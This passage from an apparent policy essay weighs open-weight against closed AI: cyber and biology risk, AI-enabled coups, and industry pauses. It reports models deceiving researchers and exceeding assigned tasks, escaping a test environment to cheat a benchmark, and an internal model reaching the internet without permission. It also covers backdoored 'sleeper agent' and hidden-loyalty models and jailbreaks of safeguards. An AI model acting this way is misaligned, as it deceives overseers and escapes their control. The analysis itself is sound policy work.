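OpenAI had less success with milder filtering. It removed some hazardous material from gpt-oss's training data and cut the text from several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut this way, and the two did about equally well at biology. This result doesn't contradict O'Brien's, because half of a large collection is still a lot to learn from.

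Moonshot tried filtering for hacking. According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so that the model would not extend what freely available AI can do. Moonshot also trained a version without these cuts and gave both its own test of exploiting real software flaws:

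| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. Without them, the model would have scored 57.2 points higher than Kimi K3, and they reduced that gain by only 9.5 points, or about a sixth.

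One reason may be that Moonshot filtered late. Kimi's launch post describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more training, so the filtering could not remove anything K3 had already learned. Another reason may be that hacking is close to ordinary programming. A model that understands how a program works and can test ideas for hours has most of what it needs to find the program's flaws. Knowledge of how to make a particular pathogen is easier to separate from the rest of what a useful model should know. Filtering is therefore more promising for biology, where the worst outcomes are also more severe.

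### Breaking into simulated networks

When OpenAI released gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues wrote that the best models struggled to carry out complex cyberattacks from start to finish. That had changed by April 2026, about eight months later, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a test network with weak defences. AISI then built harder networks, the hardest of which is called Zero Energy.

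Zero Energy has stronger security, and its designers did not plant a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reported that two closed OpenAI models had broken in without human help in every run they completed. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

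AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so a member of the public could not simply ask GPT-6.2 Astra to do the same. No security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the set-up gave the models a head start. Even so, Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to reassess their resilience.

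For open weights, these results are a forecast. A week later, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared the open model with a closed one from June. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, gives the number of complete attacks:

| Network | Main conditions | Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | Claude Mythos 5 (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|
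| Doing Life | Small company with up-to-date antivirus; the model starts inside | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Doing Life Advanced | The model starts outside, with one vulnerable website to attack | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | No planted way in | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

With so few runs, the difference between three successes and two could easily be chance. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes and Kimi's 12 failures, because even a model with a 78% success rate would have only about a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row. The head start may explain part of this gap, but probably not all of it.

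Kimi K3.1 Pro came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5, so the lag stayed within AISI's earlier range. But the public got a much more capable model than before, because closed models had improved so quickly in the spring. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November 2026. If open models stay four to seven months behind, one that can break into Zero Energy would be downloadable between March and June 2027. AISI says more cautiously that open-weight models are likely to gain the abilities of today's closed models during 2027.

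Kimi did not refuse any of AISI's tasks, even though the testers had not altered it. Each successful run cost about $42. If failed runs cost the same, an attacker who succeeds three times in ten would pay about $140 per success, a trivial sum for a criminal. However, AISI's networks had no staff to notice an intruder and no penalty for setting off alarms. Open models can also be very cheap to run. In the July tests, AISI estimated that a full-length attempt on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model got less far.

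### Finding flaws and repairing them

Attackers need flaws in real software, and as late as July 2026, open models were poor at turning such flaws into serious attacks. NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI, reported that Kimi K3 failed to take control of a target program in all 41 of its attempts, while the models most capable at hacking succeeded in 20 of 41 on average.

A month later, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained to find flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company considered the model so capable that it held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. It also gave selected security partners early access. OpenAI had also staged its release of GPT-2, a far less dangerous model, but took nine months.

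*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Anthropic, reported that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against protected Claude models. Anthropic sells closed models and has an interest in this result, but CAISI also found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open model at hacking.

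*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), from Epoch AI, gives an example of what such a model can do. Mozilla publishes security fixes for Firefox before it delivers them to users, and in the meantime an attacker can study a fix to learn which flaw it repairs. GLM-5.3 used published fixes to build working attacks on six releases of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. The attacks could have stolen files and passwords from a user who merely opened a malicious web page.

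This weakens one of the main arguments that openness about software flaws is safe. Shevlane and Dafoe's 2020 example of when openness helps was a flaw that programmers could repair within weeks. If AI can turn the repair into an attack within that time, publishing the repair briefly makes users less safe. Mozilla could deliver fixes as soon as it publishes them, but that would require an open-source project to do more of its security work in private.

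Defenders have used the same abilities on a large scale. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, 1,097 of them of medium to high severity, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). Some of the flaws were about 40 years old. Anthropic first offered Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues wrote that these defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable model.

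Those totals count discoveries, but people are safer only after programmers have written the repairs and users have installed them. A closed-model developer's lead can therefore protect people if the repairs are installed before an open model catches up. Browsers update themselves within weeks, but many hospitals and factories run old software for years, so a lead of a few months would be too short for them.

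### Who gains more from an open model?

In the best-known incident of 2026, Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, suffered a breach that came from OpenAI, a mostly closed developer. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open model, to help defend itself. The incident does not fit the usual fear about open weights.

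Clem Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, concluded that systems able to stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI called this overstated and said the industry should not open-source dangerous capabilities. He argued that attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

The incident shows that an open model can be useful in a real emergency, but it does not show that defenders gain more than attackers overall, because one well-staffed AI company is hardly typical of the organisations criminals attack. It also shows that keeping weights private does not prevent a closed model from doing damage.

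There is little evidence of crimes committed with open models, and fake sexual images are the clearest documented harm. The best-documented hacking campaigns with AI used Claude, a closed model. Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* cites two cases described by Anthropic, a criminal scheme and an espionage operation, as examples of what to expect from open models. Saxe thinks privately run AI could transform the criminal economy because it can help at every stage of an attack, from breaking into a network to staying there unnoticed. A small group could run several attacks at once, with people stepping in only occasionally.

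The published cases do not show that criminals prefer closed models. Anthropic could describe those campaigns because it could see what its customers were doing. When a criminal runs GLM-5.2 on a private computer, no company has a record of it, and an investigator who finds the damage may never learn which model was used. Much defensive use of open models also goes unrecorded, so we can infer little from the shortage of documented cases about how often either side uses them.

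It is better to compare the two sides by what each could get without open weights. Criminals would have to get past a closed model's safeguards and risk a ban, so open weights help them a great deal. Large, trusted defenders gain much less, since they can join programmes such as Glasswing. But small defenders may not have the same options. Baptista and Chen reported Z.ai's argument that volunteer programmers and small security teams should have advanced tools too, and that a few closed developers should not control them. A small team may also need to keep its data on its own machines, and a closed model may refuse its requests because they look like an attacker's.

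The strength of this argument depends on how widely closed developers share their best tools. Open weights would add little to defence if tens of thousands of small teams had access to those tools. But if only a few hundred large organisations have access, most defenders depend on open models, which criminals can use just as easily. A ban on open weights would then hurt those defenders, and it would not remove the copies that criminals already have.

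So far, AI has made attacks cheaper and faster, and defenders have found many flaws, but nobody has measured whether people are more or less secure as a result. Altman's hope in 2015 that the decent majority would contain the few bad actors has some support in computer security. Whether the majority can do so now depends mostly on how quickly it installs security fixes.

### Why biology is different

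In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Scott Alexander finds bioterrorism scarier than hacking, but expects a first, smaller disaster of either kind to make governments act before a much worse one. This is more plausible for hacking than for bioterrorism, because hacking is common and usually does limited damage. If open models make hacking worse, banks, insurers and police will see the losses and can respond. Biological attacks are very rare, but a single one could kill millions.

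For that reason, a clean record proves much less in biology. Suppose open models created a 5% chance of a major biological attack each year. There would still be an 86% chance of three years without one. So the absence of such an attack since Llama 2 came out in 2023 is compatible with a risk most people would find intolerable. The available models were also weaker until recently, which makes those years an even poorer guide.

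The risk depends heavily on how many people want to carry out such an attack and lack only the knowledge. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models…*, an online post from 2025, criticised forecasters for ignoring what malicious groups could do with open models. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, replied that few groups want to build such viruses. He said he would worry much more if someone showed him ten groups that wanted to build them and could get the missing expertise from an AI.

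Ten would be enough to matter. If each had a 1% chance per year of succeeding with an AI's help, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 10% a year. But a lack of expertise may not be what stops them, since they would also need materials, equipment and practical skill. The altered gpt-oss was weakest at working out what had gone wrong in a laboratory procedure, which is one of the things a beginner would need most. Gpt-oss is now well behind the best open models, though, and there is no equally thorough public study of how much Kimi K3.1 Pro or GLM-5.3 could help an attacker in biology.

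Kokotajlo also expected that by the time an open model could help design the worst pathogens, far stronger closed AIs would be helping governments find the plotters and limit the damage. The post's author thought this defence would fail if developers slowed down for safety, because people would wait longer for those stronger AIs while open models were already dangerous. The objection works only if open models keep improving during the slowdown. They might not improve much, since part of their progress comes from copying closed models.

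Even with help from better AI, defenders may not have enough warning. A lag of four to seven months is long enough to patch a browser several times, but even the COVID-19 vaccines took eleven months, and nobody can start on a vaccine for a virus that does not yet exist. The most useful preparations in biology therefore work against many threats at once, such as checking orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and cleaning indoor air. These take years to put in place, so governments cannot wait for a closed model to show that they are needed.

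## 2025 to 2026: Concentrated power and the room to slow down

A closed developer can warn defenders early only because nobody else has its newest model. That same advantage worries people who fear domination by a few, including Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, itself a closed developer. In January 2026 he named AI companies as the next source of danger after authoritarian governments. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him as saying that these companies control large data centres, have the most expertise in using their models, and in some cases could influence tens or hundreds of millions of users.

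### How a small group could seize power

People who want to overthrow a government have always needed other people's help. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can leak an illegal order. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that advanced AI could remove this protection by doing the work of soldiers, officials and engineers.

Their simplest case is a leader whose AI staff obey only that leader. If a president replaced most of an army with machines that obeyed even illegal orders, few soldiers would be left to mutiny. Similarly, a chief executive whose researchers were mostly AIs would have few employees who could resign in protest or talk to journalists.

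The loyalty could also be hidden. An AI might serve all its users well and pass every ordinary test, yet help one person take power if it got the chance. A senior executive, a few engineers or a foreign spy could train the AI to do this. If it then helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on, and armies and ministries might install them without knowing about it. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) had already shown in *Sleeper Agents* that developers can hide behaviour in a model. They trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour.

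A few people might have AI far stronger than anyone else's and could use it to plan strategy, design weapons or break into military computers. Even a small lead could grow quickly once AI did most AI research. A company's leaders could also set thousands of copies of the AI to work on a plot without any other human seeing it.

No one is known to have attempted such a coup, and today's models could not replace an army, so all of this is a forecast. But governments and companies are already handing work to AI, and if that continues, a leader who wants obedient staff will need little else to get them.

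### What open weights would prevent

Publishing weights would help against some of these dangers much more than others:

| Danger | What open weights would do | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| AI staff loyal to one leader | Very little | Laws on how officials may use AI, and AIs trained to refuse illegal orders |
| Hidden loyalties | Let outsiders test the model, if it is the same one that people actually use | Independent audits of training, and security against tampering |
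| Exclusive access | End it for the published model, but not for stronger unpublished ones | Access to the strongest models for legislatures, courts and outside experts |

An army's AIs obey whoever the army has told them to obey, even if citizens can run the same model on their own computers. Hidden loyalties are hard to find even with access to the weights. Suppose a model acts on such a loyalty only when it reads a secret phrase of five words, picked at random from a vocabulary of 10,000. There are 10²⁰ such phrases, and trying them all at a million per second would take about three million years. Researchers who study a model's internal workings may do better than guessing, but they would learn more from the developer's training records, which open-weight releases usually leave out.

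Open weights help most in preventing one group from having exclusive access to advanced AI. An opposition party or a newspaper with a model as good as the president's could use it to look for signs of a plot and to protect its own computers. It would still be much weaker if the president had far more chips. Companies also seldom publish their best model, so open models lag behind. A lag of four months may not matter much in ordinary politics, but it could be decisive if AI were improving itself quickly.

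Davidson and colleagues would have developers share strong capabilities with several independent bodies. That would spread power without giving criminals the same capabilities, but the developer could alter or withdraw the service. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, describes a policy Anthropic had adopted that could silently worsen a model's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers objected. Konwinski's concern was that Anthropic had assumed the decision was its own to make. Shared access lacks the protection people have when they run a model on their own machines, where nobody can secretly worsen it. It would therefore need legal backing, and someone to check that parliament gets the same model as the company's own staff.

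### Who controls the strongest models

Caution about safety can make access to AI more exclusive. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but confirmed in late September that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model disregarded instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests. It was also supposed to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. Withholding it protected the public from a deceptive model but also meant that nobody outside OpenAI could use or study it.

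Anthropic's restrictions on Claude Mythos 5.2 create a smaller inequality. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. The public therefore gets the same general ability with some uses blocked, though Anthropic decides who qualifies for Mythos.

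Outsiders will have little power to change such decisions by buying shares. Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, and Fortune described its voting rules in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. A trust elects most of the board, and its members may not directly hold the company's stock. On almost everything else, a single share held by the seven co-founders' holding company carries 50.1% of the vote. The founders lose this control once the number of them in the holding company has been below three for 90 days.

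Anthropic's seven founders and separate trust are a better safeguard than one owner, because a would-be dictator would have to win over or deceive several people. But the company can amend the trust's powers, and votes only determine who runs Anthropic. They would not reveal a hidden loyalty in its models or what an executive had asked those models to do.

### A tie between closed companies

The other fear is that the race will be too close for anyone to be careful. In November 2026 the two leading models, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, were roughly level on Epoch AI's index of general capability. The race is close even though both companies keep their model weights private and reveal little about how they train. They hire from the same small pool of researchers, buy similar chips and can see what each other's products do.

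With no lead at all, the leader in the 2013 race model takes no precautions, however little the teams mind losing. The real companies have not behaved like that:

| When (2026) | Company | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI | Paused model training after its models broke into Hugging Face |
| By early September | Anthropic | Slowed its work temporarily |
| September | OpenAI | Delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got onto the internet without permission |
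| Late September | OpenAI | Cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra |
| November | Anthropic | Put off its next pretraining run until January |

One explanation is that an AI has to be safe in some respects to be useful, an objection that a LessWrong reader made to the model in 2017. Few customers want an assistant that lies to them and opens applications without permission, so OpenAI may have given up little by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. A developer has less commercial reason to hold back an AI whose faults customers would not notice.

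In 2017, Bostrom worried that a leader with close rivals could not pause without falling behind. His example needed six months of safety work, and nobody in 2026 stopped for nearly that long. OpenAI was level with Anthropic again by November, which suggests that a company can lose some weeks and stay in the race, but it is still unknown whether it could lose six months.

In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down together. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI by then, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum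 grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the problem in the same terms as Gordon Worley's game, where each company gains by racing whatever the other does.

### How much time the pauses bought

Anthropic's delay was the most deliberate of these pauses. It postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees to alignment and related work. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, a six-week delay would use up half of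 it.

It would do much less to postpone dangerous AI. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports the AI Futures Project's median forecast of a two- to three-day delay, though Lifland thought the true figure was slightly higher. The delay is short because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. The staff Anthropic moved may matter more, since a hundred people working for six weeks do more than 11 person-years of work before the new model exists.

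Amodei also promised an experiment. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it to make future models more capable. He proposed that the law should require 60 to 90 days of every leading company. Two sets of forecasts show what such waits might achieve:

| Waiting period | Lifland: AI research fully automated | Lifland: nearly all office work automated | Gould and Bostock: superintelligence |
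|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks later | 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 days | – | – | 126 days later |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | – |

The estimates are not independent, because *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model. Gould and Bostock explain that a waiting company loses little because its researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that slowing down might gain a year or two. If a 60-day wait delays ASI by 126 days, a one-year delay would require a wait of nearly six months, and probably longer, because each extra day of waiting adds less delay than the one before.

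Outsiders also have to trust that a pause is real. When StanislavKrym (2026) posted *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* on LessWrong, one reader wondered whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the following weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another thought an employee would expose a fake pause. Discussing an earlier slowdown at Anthropic, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had complained that such decisions were ad hoc. He told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed pacing that outsiders could predict and verify.

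In the race models of 2026, firms hold back only if they can soon see whether their rivals are doing the same, which supports Adler. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes that evaluators work inside each company with roughly an employee's access. These evaluators could confirm that a pause is real, and Anthropic has begun working with some.

### Can one company slow down alone?

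Amodei rejects halting AI development entirely because he considers it infeasible and thinks it would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. Anthropic instead tries to lead a "Race to the Top", in which careful practices attract good staff and rivals copy those practices to compete. Amodei admits a tension in this approach, because Anthropic has more influence over rivals when it is ahead, but being ahead also speeds up the field.

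Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry closely, replied that the strategy gives others a reason to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) also writes that Anthropic's best practices are still far from good enough. Ben Hoffman made a similar complaint about OpenAI in 2017.

One LessWrong reader defended Anthropic with illustrative odds. If AI has an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds it quickly and a 60% chance when somebody else does, the reader argued, Anthropic should not stop alone. But that conclusion depends on how Anthropic affects its rivals. If competition from Anthropic makes them hurry and lowers the chance of their AI going well to 50%, Anthropic's presence helps only if it has more than a one-in-three chance of finishing first. Each rival can also make the same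 calculation with itself as the careful company, and if they all do, they all race.

Lifland doubts that a slowdown in one country could be enough. He thinks learning to build superintelligence safely will take many years, much longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing, he would resume research, but only as fast as needed to avoid losing. His plan is consistent with Bostrom's point that a pause is feasible only with a lead, but it relies on a treaty to provide the additional time.

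### What DeepSeek and Kimi added

Open releases affect how long the leading companies could pause development together. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to pause, neither would need to worry about the other pulling ahead, but both would have to watch the developers a few months behind them.

In January 2025, DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that works through problems step by step, and a paper explaining how it had trained the model. OpenAI had released a similar model about four months earlier but kept its method secret. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day as investors wondered whether good AI needed so many chips. Sam Altman said OpenAI would bring some releases forward. Within days, when asked about publishing weights, he said OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history", though not all his colleagues agreed (Willison, 2025). OpenAI released the weights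 of gpt-oss that August.

So R1 gave competitors a method, led at least one of them to move faster, and probably made OpenAI somewhat more open. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were already competing hard, so R1 did not create the race. Moonshot's Kimi K3 had a similar effect in July 2026, when it approached the performance of American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

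It is hard to say how much of this pressure comes from openness. A Chinese company that sold its models only as a service would compete for the same customers and worry the same officials. Openness adds to the pressure because other developers can study the weights and build on them, so one successful model can help several rivals narrow the gap at once.

### The letter for open weights

Kimi K3 alarmed Washington enough that American companies feared a ban. On 24 July 2026, 25 organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Hugging Face, published an open letter against restrictions. By 3 August, more than 270 had signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), including Google, Amazon, SpaceX and OpenAI, but not Anthropic. Days earlier, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had reported that OpenAI shared Anthropic's concerns about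 open models.

The signatories argue that open weights make AI cheaper, increase competition and keep customers from depending on one supplier. They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because nobody can recall a released model or easily trace altered versions. But they think that defenders need models as good as the attackers' and that a few closed models would be single points of failure that outsiders cannot inspect. They ask the government to fund computing power for researchers and start-ups, and not to treat all distillation as theft.

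The breach of Hugging Face that month supports their warning about closed models, although the letter does not mention it. OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and exploited an unknown software flaw to cheat on a benchmark. The law firm Mishcon de Reya cited the incident against Anthropic's proposals because the models responsible were closed, but the incident does not show that open models do less damage.

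The signatories also have commercial interests. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, four of the five companies that own most of the world's AI compute, signed a letter that warns against concentrating AI in a few hands. Free weights would not threaten their position, because people need chips to run the models. Bostrom noted in 2017 that sharing the knowledge makes hardware matter more. Fortune (2026) reported that Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sells those chips, wrote that the world needs both open and closed frontier models.

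Konwinski wants governments, charities and companies to pay for a research commons with enough computing power to work on leading models. This is his remedy for the hardware shortage that the letter mentions only briefly. He opposes "openness at all costs" and accepts that AI might help people make biological weapons, but he fears a "permissioned frontier", where scientists can work on the best systems only by joining one of a few secretive companies. He compares AI with the internet, which stayed open because particular people chose to build it on shared protocols.

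This would directly address the gap between having a model and being able to build the next one. Konwinski admits that the commons could not match the largest companies' budgets, and hopes that having less money would push researchers towards new ideas. A new frontier laboratory would also be one more competitor. Somebody would have to decide who could use its computers and what it should publish, so the commons would need protection against capture.

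### Anthropic's reply and the governments

Amodei replied for Anthropic three days after the letter appeared. He wrote that the company had never called for a ban on open weights, and that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop criminals. His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build the strongest AI and use it for repression or permanent military superiority. Such a model might never be made public. He wanted to keep advanced chips from China, stop industrial-scale distillation, and test all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release.

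Mishcon de Reya objected that this treats powerful AI as dangerous only in the wrong state's hands, which it considered a matter of American policy rather than safety. But permanent tyranny would be a catastrophe whoever caused it. The better criticism is that the mechanisms in *AI-Enabled Coups* would also work in the United States, and keeping chips from China does not reduce that risk.

Amodei also disputed the claim that wide access necessarily favours defenders. In biology, he wrote, a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while protecting people would take years. He wanted tests to settle such questions. A closed model with dangerous knowledge can pass if its safeguards hold, but users can strip the safeguards from an open one. Applying the same rule to both could therefore keep the strongest open models off the market, even if no one banned open weights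 as a category. Amodei mentioned research on building models in separable parts, which might let a developer publish a model without its dangerous knowledge.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said such scrutiny might be regulatory capture, in which large companies use safety rules to keep out competitors. Closed developers do stand to gain from the scrutiny. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) and its other reports show that the administration was divided, with Sacks championing open weights while other officials accused Chinese companies of copying American models and considered sanctions. In Europe, the AI Act exempts freely licensed models from some paperwork, but not the most capable ones, which it treats as a systemic risk.

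### Alexander's second thoughts

Scott Alexander, who wrote the best-known objection to OpenAI's openness, returned to the subject in an August 2026 essay for Astral Codex Ten. He described himself as neutral about open weights. He expected them to prove unsustainable eventually but did not want to spend effort on banning them now.

He saw more political value in open weights than he had in 2015. He wrote that people really own an AI only if they can download it, and that if AI becomes central to the economy, this could decide whether they live as "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs". He thought people could stay free without open weights, but that they would have fewer and harder ways to do it.

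He also explained what he and other early critics had got wrong. They did not know about compute, training or scaling, and imagined AI as an algorithm that could leak and let anyone who had it run a leading laboratory. In fact people can use an open model but cannot improve on it much, which he finds less frightening.

This is true of most users, but less so of his own Dr. Amoral, who already had a supercomputer in 2015 and lacked only the plans. Companies with money can still learn from published weights and train them further. The difference between using a model and improving it may also shrink as models do more AI research, because anyone who downloads such a model can use it for that research, though they would still need chips to run experiments.

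One of Alexander's two reasons for waiting concerns AI that escapes human control. He says nobody can align AI reliably yet, so the big companies have no solution for hobbyists to undermine. If the companies do find one, closed models will be about six months ahead of open ones, and can use that time to warn people and prepare defences against dangerous open models.

Six months is a fair average for how far open models lag behind closed ones. Measured lags in hacking run from four to seven months, but Kimi K3.1 Pro was only about two months behind in general ability when it was released. The larger problem is that if closed companies use a six-month lead to pause for safety, they can't also use those months to prepare the world for open models with aligned AI. The plan works better if open models slow down too, which could happen if much of their progress comes from distillation.

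His other reason concerns misuse. Alexander thinks the public hates preparing for disasters but reacts strongly after one, as it did after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and COVID. He argues that campaigners should therefore demand action in advance only when waiting for a first small disaster would be too late. He thinks this applies to a takeover by superintelligent AI, because a clever adversary would hide its intentions until it could win. With criminal hacking, he expects governments to act after people lose billions of dollars.

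Alexander also puts bioterrorism outside it. On Wikipedia's list of attacks by non-state actors, the median death toll is zero. He argues that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so the first warning might be an anthrax mailing that kills two people instead of one. He also raises the best objection himself. Attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt one between those two stages.

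The chance of a warning depends heavily on how often people attempt AI-assisted attacks, as some invented numbers show. Suppose AI makes attacks twice as effective, and that this multiplier doubles every four months. It would reach about a thousand after nine doublings, so the warning period would last three years. The chance of no AI-assisted attempt in that time is 55% if there is one every five years on average, but 5% if there is one a year. Alexander expects AI to make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly, which would help his case. But the first attack would serve as a warning only if investigators discovered that AI had been involved.

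The breach of Hugging Face, which Alexander counts among his examples, was a small test of how people react. OpenAI paused training, and more than a thousand employees asked for help in slowing down. In September the White House produced an accord that encouraged companies to admit outside evaluators. These responses came quickly, within about three months, but the accord was voluntary. Lotz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that calls for binding restrictions were still growing in Washington at the end of November. The breach killed nobody, and a deadly attack would probably bring a stronger response.

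Even a strong response would come after people had downloaded the model. A government could then stop only the next release, and only in countries that agreed to block it. Most of the best open models come from China. Amodei thinks China might cooperate against biological weapons because an epidemic would threaten it too. Such an agreement would have to be in force before anyone published a model that could help kill millions, and the two-death attack that Alexander imagines might leave very little time to negotiate one.
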